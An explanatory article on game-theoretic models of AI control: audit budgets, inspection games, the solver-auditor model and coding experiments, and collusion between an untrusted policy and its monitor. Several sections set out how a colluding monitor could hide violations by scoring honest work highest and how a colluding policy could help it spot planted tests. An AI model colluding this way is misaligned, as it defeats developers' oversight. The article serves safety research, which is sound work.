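# Game-theoretic models of collusion in AI control protocols

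## Monitoring an AI system as a game

An AI control protocol is a set of safeguards that a developer places around an AI system to prevent harm even if the system is working against the developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term this way. A common safeguard is a control monitor, which *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes as a secondary AI system that watches a primary one for misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with what people intended. Game-theoretic models of collusion are used to study what happens to such a protocol when the two AI systems cooperate against the developer.

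Developers use AI systems as monitors mainly because people cannot read everything. Systems of many AI agents may involve millions of interactions a day, far more than human overseers can follow, according to Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitors more than 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. But the developer is then relying on a second system whose intentions nobody has confirmed either. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call the unverified alignment of overseer AIs a core research gap, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that a safety argument built on automated monitoring can fail if the monitor colludes with the system it watches.

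Game theory studies how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that the players rank by their own preferences and that sometimes none of them intended (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*). The branch closest to AI monitoring is the theory of inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee follows rules that the inspectee has a reason to break. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lists arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and environmental pollution among the applications.

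### A thousand tasks and twenty audits

Suppose a developer gives a capable AI system 1,000 programming tasks and can have people closely check only 20 of the results. This example and its numbers are invented for illustration. The game has three players.

The *designer* is the developer, who sets the rules and wants to prevent or catch violations. The *policy*, a machine-learning term for anything that selects actions, is the capable, untrusted AI system that does the work. On each task it either works honestly or commits a violation, for instance by hiding a security flaw in the code. The *monitor* is the second AI system, which reads all 1,000 results and gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 100 but cannot block anything.

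An *audit* is a resource-intensive check that reveals for certain whether one piece of work contains a violation. The designer's *audit budget* is 20 audits.

The designer first chooses a rule for selecting which tasks to audit, such as "audit the 20 highest scores" or "draw 20 tasks at random". The policy then completes the whole batch, the monitor scores it, and the designer carries out the audits. The policy's information includes what it did on every task and possibly the rule, but not which tasks a random draw will pick. The monitor has access to the work, while the designer sees only the 1,000 scores and 20 audit results and has no direct information about the other 980 tasks.

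Small changes to this timetable can alter the game considerably. In the model von Stengel analyses, inspections take place one period at a time and the inspectee can count them, so it can break the rules freely after the last one. A policy that submits its whole batch before the first audit never gets that opportunity.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. When we assign payoffs to an AI system, we assume that its behaviour consistently favours some outcomes over others, whether or not it has desires as people do.

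In the first case, the policy is certain to commit exactly one violation in the batch, and the designer has no useful scores. The policy picks the task for the violation, and the designer picks 20 tasks to audit. If an audit finds the violation, the designer gets 1 and the policy gets −1. Otherwise, both get 0. The payoffs always add up to zero, so this is a *zero-sum game*.

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player. If the designer always audits the first 20 tasks, the policy's best response is to put the violation in any of the remaining 980. If the policy always puts the violation in task 500, the designer's best response is to audit any selection of tasks that includes it. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player can always improve by switching.

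The game is stable again once the players randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a rule for choosing at random with given probabilities. Suppose the designer draws 20 tasks and the policy chooses one, each uniformly at random. The designer then finds the violation with probability 20/1,000, or 2%. Neither player can improve on this figure by favouring some tasks, because the other is equally likely to choose any of them.

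The pair of strategies is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Let U be the designer's expected payoff and V the policy's. The designer's strategy D and the policy's strategy P form an equilibrium if U(D, P) ≥ U(D′, P) for every alternative D′ and V(D, P) ≥ V(D, P′) for every alternative P′.

Another encyclopedia entry titled *Game Theory*, separate from the Stanford one, splits the informal idea into two conditions: each player acts optimally given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. The second condition is hard to meet when one player is a newly trained AI system facing a rule it has never encountered. The designer's 2% does not depend on this condition, because a random draw catches the violation 2% of the time even if the policy is confused, badly informed, or much cleverer than the designer. The best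 result the designer can guarantee, whatever the adversary does, is called the *maximin value*, and in this game it is a 2% chance of detection.

### What the designer gains by announcing a rule

A real policy might also commit no violation, in which case the game need not be zero-sum. An honest batch that nobody had to audit is good for the designer and may give the policy an acceptable payoff. The table gives illustrative payoffs for a single task, with the designer's listed first.

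| | Policy works honestly | Policy commits a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Designer audits | −1, 0 | −1, −49 |
| Designer does not audit | 0, 0 | −100, +1 |

The designer loses 1 in staff time for each audit and 100 for each undetected violation. A detected violation adds no further loss, because the designer can undo it. The policy gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 49 from a detected one, perhaps because the developer would then retrain it.

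Fixed choices are unstable here for the same reason as in von Stengel's model. The inspector prefers to inspect only if there is a violation to find, and the inspectee prefers to violate only if nobody is inspecting. With the payoffs in the table, the players reach equilibrium when the designer audits 2% of tasks and the policy commits violations on 1% of them. At that audit rate, a violation brings the policy 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 49 = 0 on average, the same as honest work. At that violation rate, the designer expects to lose 0.01 × 100 = 1 by leaving a task unaudited, the same as the cost of an audit. Neither side can therefore gain by changing its rate. Over 1,000 tasks, the designer loses 1,000 on average: 20 from audits and 980 from violations on unaudited tasks.

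Now suppose the designer announces beforehand that it will audit 20 randomly drawn tasks every time, and binds itself to do so. This *commitment* makes the situation a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds to what it sees. The policy again breaks even on a violation. Game theorists usually assume that it then works honestly, since the designer could break the tie by adding a 21st audit. The designer's loss falls from 1,000 to 20, with the same number of audits as before.

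von Stengel, following earlier work by Michael Maschler, proves a result of this kind for inspections spread over many periods. An inspector who commits to the same random schedule that he would have used anyway gets a better payoff, because the inspectee obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and argue that it applies naturally to inspection.

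The designer must be bound to the announced probabilities because, once the policy works honestly, every audit comes back clean, and a designer free to reconsider would be tempted to skip the audits to save staff time. A policy that expected this would start committing violations again. The designer also announces only the probabilities and keeps secret which 20 tasks will be audited, since a policy that knew them would commit its violations on the others. In the zero-sum game above, an announcement makes no difference, because the policy commits its violation anyway and the random draw finds it 2% of the time.

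### What counts as collusion

The designer can detect violations much more often by using the monitor, which the analysis has so far left out. If an honest monitor places the single violation from the earlier policy among its 20 highest scores 80% of the time, auditing those 20 tasks raises the chance of detection from 2% to 80%.

If the monitor is colluding, the same rule lets the policy work honestly on 20 tasks and commit violations on the other 980 undetected, because the monitor can give the 20 honest results the highest scores. The designer's 20 audits then find no violations. With the payoffs in the table, the designer loses 98,020, compared with 20 under the random draw it had committed to.

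In the monitoring problem, *collusion* is coordination between the policy and the monitor that hides violations from the designer. General definitions of collusion are similar but differ in what else they require. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as secret cooperation between several actors to achieve shared goals, typically to the detriment of others. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) adds that the coordination departs from the system designer's intended rules. It includes both explicit collusion, through messages or central control, and tacit collusion, which can arise from shared incentives without direct communication. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which agents that do not communicate, at least implicitly, are only coordinating or cooperating.

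The wider definition is more useful for a designer with 20 audits. A monitor that gives violations low scores because it has inferred what would benefit the policy does the same damage as one that received a message. The definition should still exclude error. Idowu and colleagues warn that shared training data and similar architectures can make AI systems look coordinated when their behaviour is only correlated. A monitor may also overlook a flaw because its training never taught it to look there, which is the same reason the policy's designers would overlook it. A designer who sees only the score cannot tell such a miss from a deliberate one.

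### Collusion with a price and collusion without one

Models of collusion differ in why the monitor would keep quiet. In the economic models, the monitor has no interest in the violation itself, so the policy has to offer it something in return for silence. This requires a *side contract*, a hidden agreement in which one colluder compensates the other for a false report. Between AI systems, the compensation might be a favour, such as a lenient score when their roles are reversed.

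An arrangement like that is fragile because the monitor may keep quiet and never receive its favour, or take the favour and report the violation anyway. Human cartels face the same difficulty, and Idowu and colleagues conclude from research on them that collusion is stable only if the colluders watch one another for cheating and can credibly punish it. The policy must also be able to match what the monitor would gain by reporting. In the table, the policy gains only 1 from an undetected violation, so it cannot do this if the designer gives the monitor a reward of 2 for each violation it correctly reports (supposing that the two rewards are in the same units).

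*Shared-goal collusion* needs no bribe. If the monitor itself gains 5 when the violation succeeds, it will turn down the designer's reward of 2, so the collusion doesn't depend on the policy keeping a promise. The designer could raise the reward above 5, but if the monitor cares more about the shared goal than about anything the designer can offer, no reward is large enough.

Two AI systems might come to share a goal because they are copies of one model, or because one developer trained both similarly. Idowu and colleagues argue that agents collude more easily when they are alike, meet repeatedly and have aligned objectives, and that agents built on one base model are more likely to settle on the same plan without discussing it. Much of their evidence comes from markets and simulated pricing, where each seller still wants its own profit. This evidence is a reason to worry about a policy and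 monitor from the same model family, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often they would collude.

This division is separate from the one between explicit and tacit collusion, which concerns how the parties coordinate. Two firms that keep prices high without communicating are colluding tacitly, but their collusion may still depend on enforcement, with each firm avoiding undercutting the other only because it fears a price war. A policy and monitor with a shared goal could collude explicitly, by exchanging detailed messages, and need no enforcement.

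### What the models try to answer

The most practical question is how to allocate the audits. Auditing the highest scores works best if the monitor is honest and worst if it is colluding. Random auditing works equally well in both cases but finds little. Idowu and colleagues recommend triggering some audits when results look suspicious and drawing others at random, so that agents cannot learn when to behave well. This recommendation does not settle how many of the 20 audits should be of each kind.

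The designer can try to find out whether its monitor is honest by using a *planted test*, or honeypot, in which it secretly adds a violation of its own to the batch and checks whether the monitor reports it. Whether this exposes a dishonest monitor depends largely on whether the monitor can tell the designer's violations from the policy's, and a colluding policy may be able to help the monitor tell them apart.

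Both answers depend on what the designer assumes about its opponents. Developers often test a protocol by appointing a *red team*, a player who chooses the adversary's behaviour to defeat the designer's rules. The most cautious assumption is that the red team controls both the policy and the monitor as a single player, and the designer looks for the rule with the highest maximin value. The economic models treat the two as separate parties with their own interests, who have to reach an agreement and keep it. The designer can then offer the monitor more than the policy does, or give the two reasons to distrust each other, but neither method helps much if the policy and monitor already share a goal.

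## One AI system auditing another without collusion

The inspection game comes from arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from a factory whose military output a treaty limits, or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) describes the same game as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler may attempt one illegal act over n days, the inspector can watch on k of those days, and the smuggler sees each inspection as it happens. The inspector scores 1 for catching the smuggler, 0 if the smuggler gets through, and q, a value between 0 and 1, if the smuggler never tries.

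Suppose there are two days, one inspection and q = 1/2. If the inspector always watches on day one, the smuggler waits for day two. If the smuggler always waits, the inspector does better to save the inspection for day two, when the smuggler will expect it and stay at home. But if the inspector always saves it, the smuggler can act safely on day one. Both players therefore have to randomise, as in the thousand-task example. The inspector watches on day one with probability 1/3, which gives an expected score of 1/3 whether the smuggler acts at once or waits (2/3 × 1/2 if the smuggler waits). The smuggler acts on day one with probability 1/3, so the inspector has no reason to prefer either day.

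Dresher solved the game for q = 1/2 and q = 1. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, extended it to non-zero-sum payoffs and introduced the idea of committing to a random schedule. Von Stengel later let the inspectee violate several times for different rewards, and found that the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. The inspector can therefore follow it without knowing about the violations he has missed, which a designer with a limited audit budget does not know about either.

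### The solver-auditor game

In these models, the inspector's payoffs are given. When the inspector is an AI system, its designer chooses many of them by training it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around this choice. Its "solver" is the policy and its "auditor" is the monitor, which here can order audits itself. In the paper, a system has an "incentive" to do something if training makes it more likely to do it, whether or not the system reasons about rewards.

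On each task, the policy works honestly with probability p_align and commits a violation otherwise. The monitor orders an audit with probability p_audit. The other symbols are rewards and costs, and the last column gives invented values for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | Policy's reward if an audit finds honest work, or if there is no audit | 0 |
| r_M | Policy's reward, usually negative, if an audit finds a violation | −1 |
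| Ω | Policy's extra gain from a violation, audited or not | 0.3 |
| r_catch | Monitor's reward for an audit that finds a violation | 1 |
| r_fp | Monitor's extra cost for auditing honest work (a false positive) | 0.6 |
| r_audit | Monitor's cost for any audit | 0.2 |

Ω is the pull towards misbehaviour that other training has left in the policy, and the designer does not set it. Agarwal and colleagues' main example is training on human approval, which can favour a plausible wrong answer over an admission of uncertainty. Ω may change during training, so they give it a time subscript.

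The policy receives r_A unless an audit finds a violation. Each violation brings it Ω, and an audit of that violation costs it the difference r_A − r_M, which is the effective penalty. Its expected payoff is therefore

U_policy = r_A + (1 − p_align) × [Ω − p_audit × (r_A − r_M)]

The monitor receives nothing if it does not audit. If it does, it earns r_catch when there is a violation, loses r_fp when there is none, and pays r_audit in either case:

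U_monitor = p_audit × [(1 − p_align) × r_catch − p_align × r_fp − r_audit]

Each player controls only the probability outside the square brackets. If the policy's bracket is positive, it does best to violate every time; if negative, it does best to work honestly every time. It is willing to mix the two only if the bracket is exactly zero, and the same is true of the monitor. Setting both brackets to zero gives the mixed equilibrium:

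p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

This is the only equilibrium as long as Ω is strictly between zero and the penalty, the monitor gains more from catching dishonest work than it loses by auditing, and auditing honest work lowers the monitor's payoff. With the example values, the policy works honestly with probability 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, and the monitor audits with probability 0.3/1 = 0.3.

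The table below gives the same example as payoffs, with the monitor's listed first.

| | Policy works honestly | Policy commits a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor audits | −0.8, 0 | +0.8, −0.7 |
| Monitor does not audit | 0, 0 | 0, +0.3 |

The players' best responses cycle through this table, as they do for the inspector and the smuggler. The designer most prefers an honest policy with no audits, but that outcome is an equilibrium only if Ω is zero.

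### Why a harsher penalty changes the monitor's behaviour

Suppose the designer triples the penalty by lowering r_M from −1 to −3. At the old audit rate of 30%, a violation has an expected payoff of 0.3 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.6 for the policy, so the policy stops committing violations. The monitor then finds only honest work and audits less. Once it audits less than 10% of the time, violations have a positive expected payoff again. In the new equilibrium, the monitor audits 10% of the time and the policy still works honestly half the time.

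This happens because the penalty appears only in the policy's bracket, and the monitor's probability adjusts to bring that bracket back to zero. The policy works honestly at the rate that keeps the monitor indifferent, and this rate stays the same because the monitor's rewards have not changed. The designer is worse off in one respect, because the share of tasks with an undetected violation rises from 35% (0.5 × 0.7) to 45% (0.5 × 0.9).

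To make the policy more honest, the designer has to change the monitor's rewards. With r_catch at 3 instead of 1, the policy works honestly 78% of the time, and the audit rate stays at 30%. Removing the penalty for false positives raises honest work to 80%. Punishing the monitor for false alarms would therefore lead to more violations in this model. Agarwal and colleagues cite other work on inspection games in which rewards for inspectors shift violation rates in unexpected directions, so these figures should not be applied to games with other rules.

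Agarwal and colleagues identify the penalty result as the "paradox of penalties", which the political scientist George Tsebelis had already described for police and offenders. Tsebelis's *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) contrasts a person deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed. The police respond to how many drivers speed, whereas rain does not respond to the person's decision. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a responsive opponent as if it were the weather.

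The fallacy matters because Gary Becker's well-known 1968 argument in the economics of crime depends on a fixed chance of detection. Becker argued that offenders weigh their gain against the probability and severity of punishment. Spengler writes that, on this view, the best deterrent combines the maximum penalty with minimal effort at detection. That conclusion no longer follows once inspectors choose their own effort in response to the crime rate. Tsebelis (1990) argued that penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium under a wide variety of conditions. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached the same result in two further models, one with incomplete information on both sides and one with more strategies.

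The result depends on two assumptions that a designer could change. The first is that the monitor's rewards are independent of the penalty. If the designer tripled r_catch along with the penalty in the example above, audits would still fall to 10%, but honest work would rise to 78%. The second is that the monitor is free to lower its audit rate, which it would not be if the designer could commit to a rate in advance.

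Experiments with people support half of the prediction. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) states the theory as a general rule that when two opponents try to outsmart each other, each player's incentives affect only the other's behaviour. According to Agarwal and colleagues, several laboratory studies, including *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009), found that inspectors inspect less when punishments rise, but that offenders also respond to the punishment more than the equilibrium predicts. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) explains the offenders' response by the limited number of steps that people reason ahead. An offender who sees a higher fine but does not work out that inspectors will inspect less commits fewer offences.

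Agarwal and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether AI systems behave more like these people or more as the equilibrium predicts.

### Changing the rewards during training

The designer can choose rewards that place the equilibrium almost anywhere, including at a point where the policy is nearly always honest and the monitor hardly ever audits, but training may not bring the two systems there. At a mixed equilibrium, neither player loses anything by changing its probabilities, and as soon as one does, the other's best response changes. Agarwal and colleagues cite results showing that common learning methods can circle such an equilibrium indefinitely, and that under one family of methods it cannot be both stable and attracting.

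The remedy relies on AI systems changing gradually during training. By adjusting the rewards as the systems change, the designer may be able to keep the pair near a good outcome that no fixed set of rewards would sustain. For example, when the monitor starts reporting less, the designer could raise the reward for catches until audits recover. The designer doesn't know Ω or how the two systems will respond, so it has to find the right adjustment by trying different rewards and measuring the results.

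Agarwal and colleagues automate this search with a controller that chooses among eight reward profiles, each a full set of rewards for both systems. One profile raises the monitor's reward for a catch from 1 to 1.7 and penalizes it for failing to flag wrong work. Another raises the policy's penalty for being caught from 1 to 1.8. The controller picks a profile, trains both systems under it for a while, and then tests them on tasks not used in training.

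The controller chooses the next profile using Thompson sampling. It draws a random score for each profile, centred on the average of that profile's past results, and picks the profile with the highest score. Recent results count for more in the average because the systems keep changing. Scores vary more for profiles the controller has tried less, so it keeps returning to them.

### The coding experiments

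The main experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for programming, one as the policy and one as the monitor. The policy received a programming problem and either wrote a Python program or abstained. The monitor read both the problem and the program, then either abstained or wrote one test that the program should fail but a correct program should pass. Agarwal and colleagues then ran the program against known tests to determine whether it was correct.

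An outcome's value to the designer was 1 for a correct program that the monitor left alone, 0.5 for a wrong program that it caught, 0.1 for an abstention by the policy, −0.3 for a correct program that the monitor flagged, and −1 for a wrong program that it missed. These values guided the controller, while the two models learned from the separate rewards in whichever profile was active.

Training ran for 80 rounds on a set of 3,609 problems. In each round, the policy trained for 75 steps with the monitor fixed, then the monitor trained for 75 steps with the policy fixed. Agarwal and colleagues compared the adaptive rewards with three baselines: keeping the controller's default profile throughout, using only rewards of 0 and 1, and training the policy alone for the same total number of steps. The table gives the reward for abstaining and what they call the policy's hallucination rate, the share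 of all samples on 200 held-out problems in which it submitted a wrong program.

| Training method | Wrong programs at the end | Policy's reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% | 0.1 to 0.55 |
| Fixed default profile | 59.8% | 0.1 |
| Fixed rewards of 0 and 1 | 60.8% | 0 |
| Policy trained alone | 62.2% | 0 |

The rate was 61.9% before training, so the baselines barely changed it. The adaptive rewards brought it 52% below the best baseline. The policies were also tested on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent programming-contest problems. The adaptive policy submitted wrong programs 56.75% of the time, 32% less often than the policy trained on fixed rewards of 0 and 1, which did so 84% of the time.

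Much of the improvement came from abstaining. To check whether the policy abstained on the right problems, Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer all of them. On LiveCodeBench, its answers failed on 99% of the problems it would have skipped and on 85% of the whole set, so it had learned to recognise many problems it could not solve. But before training, the model also submitted wrong programs on about 85% of LiveCodeBench. This suggests that training made it more cautious there without making it much better at programming.

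The 52% is a fairer comparison than the 32%, because the fixed default profile gave the same 0.1 reward for abstaining as most of the controller's profiles. The fixed rewards of 0 and 1 gave nothing for abstaining, which left the policy no incentive to skip a problem it would probably get wrong. Rewarding abstention is not enough by itself, however. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the policy alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of the held-out samples and on every LiveCodeBench problem.

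The run with the fixed default profile comes closest to the paradox of penalties. Midway through training, its monitor abstained 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the policy's progress: as correct programs became more common, the default rewards gave the monitor too little reason to keep checking. The held-out results fit this explanation less well, since about 60% of the programs sampled there were still wrong at the end. The default profile also penalized the monitor 2 for an invalid test, twice the reward for a catch, and did not penalize silence about a wrong program. Under those rewards, a monitor that had trouble writing valid tests would have learned to stay silent even if the policy had never improved.

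It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. By the end, its estimates for the eight profiles lay between 0.260 and 0.278, and it had used each one between 8 and 11 times. Switching among profiles may have helped even though no profile clearly stood out. A run that switched at random would help to distinguish the effect of switching from the effect of the controller's choices, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report one.

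The main comparison used only one training run per method, so the differences could partly reflect chance. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive policy also scored lower than the original model on the designer's own scale because it abstained so often. Programming is an unusually easy setting for this kind of training, since tests can determine whether a program works. The wrong programs in these experiments came from a small model guessing, with no sign of a plan to cause harm, so the results provide little evidence about a capable policy that hides its violations on purpose.

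### Reviewing what the monitor leaves alone

Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but did not test, a safeguard against a silent monitor. A judge, such as a person or a more expensive evaluation, reviews every answer that the monitor flags and a random share ρ of those it does not. The random choice comes after the monitor's decision and stays hidden from both systems. If the judge finds an error that the monitor missed, the designer can penalise both systems.

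If the judge is always right, the policy loses an average of ρ × (r_A − r_M) per violation even when the monitor never flags anything, so it is better off working honestly whenever this loss exceeds Ω. With the values from the earlier example, ρ has to be above 30%, and tripling the penalty lowers that threshold to 10%. Here the harsher penalty does deter the policy, because the monitor cannot respond by reducing ρ.

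A judge that makes mistakes weakens the deterrent. Suppose it condemns 80% of the violations it reviews and 10% of the honest work, and the monitor still flags nothing. A violation then raises the chance of being punished after review by only 70 percentage points, so the threshold rises from 30% to about 43% (0.3/0.7). If the monitor flags honest work more often than violations, deterrence can fail altogether, because honest work then reaches the judge more often.

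### What the model leaves out

In the solver-auditor game, each player takes the other's probability as given and adjusts only its own, and the two never make an agreement. Agarwal and colleagues recognise that a policy and a monitor may collude, and say their experiments do not establish robustness to collusion.

In the example, both players expect a payoff of 0 per task at the original equilibrium. If they agreed that the monitor would stop auditing and the policy would violate every time, the policy would gain 0.3 per task and the monitor would still receive 0. The policy could then transfer 0.1 of its gain to the monitor, leaving both better off. Like other side contracts, this deal is fragile, because the monitor would earn 0.8 by breaking it and auditing.

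The model also leaves out shared-goal collusion, because the monitor's payoff includes no gain from the violation itself. In the example, a monitor that valued each undetected violation at more than 0.8 would never audit, even if the policy committed a violation on every task.

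## How to spend a limited audit budget

In the solver-auditor game, a harsher penalty did not reduce violations because the monitor responded by auditing less. A designer who commits to an audit rate rules out that response. The policy's decision then depends only on the announced rate, what it gains from a violation and what it loses if caught.

### The audit rate that deters a violation

Suppose an undetected violation brings the policy g more than honest work would, and a detected one leaves it f worse off. If the designer audits each task with probability p, a violation changes the policy's expected payoff by

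(1 − p) × g − p × f

The policy gains nothing by violating when this is zero or negative, which happens when

p ≥ g / (g + f)

An announced rate of g/(g + f) therefore deters the violation, on the usual assumption that a policy works honestly when its expected payoff is the same either way. The formula gives the 2% in the earlier example, where g was 1 and f was 49. In some models, including the solver-auditor game, the violator keeps its gain even after an audit finds the violation, but receives a penalty F. Then f = F − g, and the required rate is g/F.

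Let g = 1 and f = 9. To deter violations, the designer must audit 10% of tasks, or 100 out of 1,000. If it can run only 50 audits, a violation still has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 for the policy, so the audits deter nothing and the policy commits a violation on every task. The audits find 50 violations and miss the other 950.

The designer can restore deterrence by raising the penalty f to 19, since 1/(1 + 19) is 5%. A designer who can't make the penalty that severe can still protect half of the tasks.

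### Spreading audits or concentrating them

To do this, the designer announces that it will draw all 50 audits at random from tasks 1 to 500. Each of those tasks then has a 10% chance of being audited, so the policy works honestly on them and commits violations on the other 500. That is still a poor result, but it leaves 500 undetected violations instead of 950. The announcement is essential because, if the designer kept the chosen half secret, the policy would face a 5% chance of an audit on every task and would commit violations on all of them.

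*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) reaches the same conclusion about traffic police. When there are few police, it is better to tell drivers which roads they patrol, because at least nobody will speed on those roads. When police are plentiful, or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding, secrecy makes drivers obey the law everywhere.

If some violations do more harm than others, the designer should protect the tasks where each audit prevents the most harm. For example, if a violation does 100 units of harm and takes a 10% audit rate to prevent, each audit prevents 1,000 units of harm. If another does 30 units but takes a 2% rate, each audit prevents 1,500, so the designer should protect tasks with the second kind of violation first. If all tasks are alike, the designer can pick the protected group at random and then announce it. *A Theory of Optimal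 Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) explains police crackdowns in this way and finds support in Belgian traffic data.

Concentrating the audits can also backfire. Suppose g is only 0.2 on 900 of the tasks and 1 on the other 100, and the designer can't tell which are which. Spreading 50 audits evenly deters every violation on the 900 tasks, because deterring a gain of 0.2 requires an audit rate of only about 2%. Concentrating them on half the tasks would deter only 500 violations. Concentration also doesn't help against a policy that commits just one violation and can choose the task, since it will choose an unprotected one.

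Within the protected group, the designer still has to audit tasks at random, since a policy that could predict the audits would avoid them. According to the Cato Institute (2022), the economic literature finds that random audits beat deterministic ones when monitoring is costly and agents can hide what they do. For the timing of inspections, however, *Timing of Inspections Predictable* shows that regular inspections are best if an agent's work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones if it mainly delays breakdowns. Preventing violations seems closer to delaying breakdowns, which would favor random inspections.

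### One audit rule for many agents

The deterrence formula covers only one kind of violation. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a designer who faces many agents, each of which can make any of several false claims. Its examples include applicants for welfare benefits and loans. The agents could also be copies of one AI system that report how thoroughly they tested their code and receive more reward for claiming more thorough testing.

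Each agent has a true type i, one of m types ranked from low to high, and reports a type k. It receives pay(k), which is larger for higher reports. The designer audits a share p_k of the reports of type k, and charges pen(k) to any agent whose report turns out to be false. A lie therefore has an expected payoff of

pay(k) − p_k × pen(k)

while an honest agent receives pay(i). The designer receives a value that depends on both the true type and the report, plus any penalties, minus the payments and a cost λ for each audit. Das and colleagues assume that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so that nobody would lie if an audit were certain.

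The designer commits to its audit rates, and the agents then settle on an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the model uses the one that is worst for the designer. This is weaker than full collusion, because each agent still does what is best for itself given what the others do, and won't accept a loss to help them.

The solution is simple because the payoff from a lie depends on the claim and not on who makes it. All liars therefore have the same best claim, or the same few equally good ones. Agents tell the truth if their honest payment is higher than the payoff from the best lie, and tell that lie if their honest payment is lower.

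The designer then has only two main choices: the lowest type that will report honestly, and the claim that any liars will make. The designer audits every other tempting claim just often enough to make it slightly less attractive than the chosen claim. The payoff from lying can still vary within a range, but the designer's payoff is linear in it, so the best value is at one end of the range. With m types, this leaves m² + m sets of audit rates to compare, or 110 for ten types. The SuccinctSearch algorithm checks all of them and comes as close to the best possible result as the designer wants.

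To use the algorithm, the designer must know how common each type is. For designers who do not, Das and colleagues provide a method that tries the candidate rates over many rounds and increasingly uses those that have worked well. Its average shortfall against the best fixed rates shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, even if the mix of types keeps changing.

A higher penalty provably never hurts the designer. If the penalty doubles, the designer can halve the audit rate, which leaves every agent's choice unchanged and saves money.

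### An example with two types

Das and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. To illustrate it with code testing, suppose half of the agents have done basic testing and half thorough testing. An agent receives 1 for claiming basic testing and 2 for claiming thorough testing, but pays a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes a false claim of thorough testing. The designer values correctly labelled work at 3 for basic testing and 4 for thorough testing, and mislabelled work at 0. Each audit costs 1. The designer has no reason to audit claims of basic testing, since no agent gains by understating its work.

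Let p be the audit rate for claims of thorough testing. An agent that did only basic testing gets 1 by telling the truth and an expected 2 − 4p by lying, so telling the truth is better once p exceeds 1/4. The deterrence formula gives the same answer. Compared with telling the truth, an undetected lie gains the agent 1, and a detected lie, which leaves it with −2, loses it 3, so the required rate is 1/(1 + 3).

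The designer's average payoff per agent is

- ½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × (4 − 2 − p) = 2 − p/2 if everyone is honest
- ½ × (0 − 2 + 4p − p) + ½ × (4 − 2 − p) = p if every agent with basic testing lies

At an audit rate of 24%, the agents lie and the designer gets 0.24. At 26%, they are honest and the designer gets 1.87. At exactly 25%, the agents with basic testing are indifferent between lying and honesty and are assumed to lie, so the designer gets only 0.25. The designer wants a rate above 25% but as close to it as possible. Its payoff can approach 1.875 but never reach it, so no algorithm can find an exactly optimal rate for this game. In practice, the designer can audit slightly more than the formula requires.

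### What a budget limit changes

In the example, the designer can always buy another audit, so an announced audit rate of 26% holds whether 500 or 1,000 agents claim thorough testing. With a fixed budget, each additional claim lowers the chance that any given claim will be audited.

Das and colleagues analyse budgets using *adaptive* rules, which set the audit rates after the reports come in. *Non-adaptive* rules fix the rates beforehand. When audits cost money but there is no fixed budget, adaptive rules give the designer no advantage, provided that penalties do not rise faster than payments in percentage terms. In the proof, the designer picks the pattern of reports it wants and, in most cases, threatens to audit everyone if the reports differ from it. A designer with a fixed budget could not carry out that threat.

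Suppose there are 1,000 agents, 500 of each type, and the designer can spend its whole budget auditing claims of thorough testing. An agent with basic testing earns 1 if it is honest. The table shows what it would earn by lying, calculated from the payments and penalties in the example.

| Audit budget | Payoff from lying if nobody else lies | Payoff from lying if all 500 lie | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
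| 100 | 1.2 | 1.6 | All 500 lie |
| 200 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Either all are honest or all 500 lie |
| 260 | −0.08 | 0.96 | All are honest |

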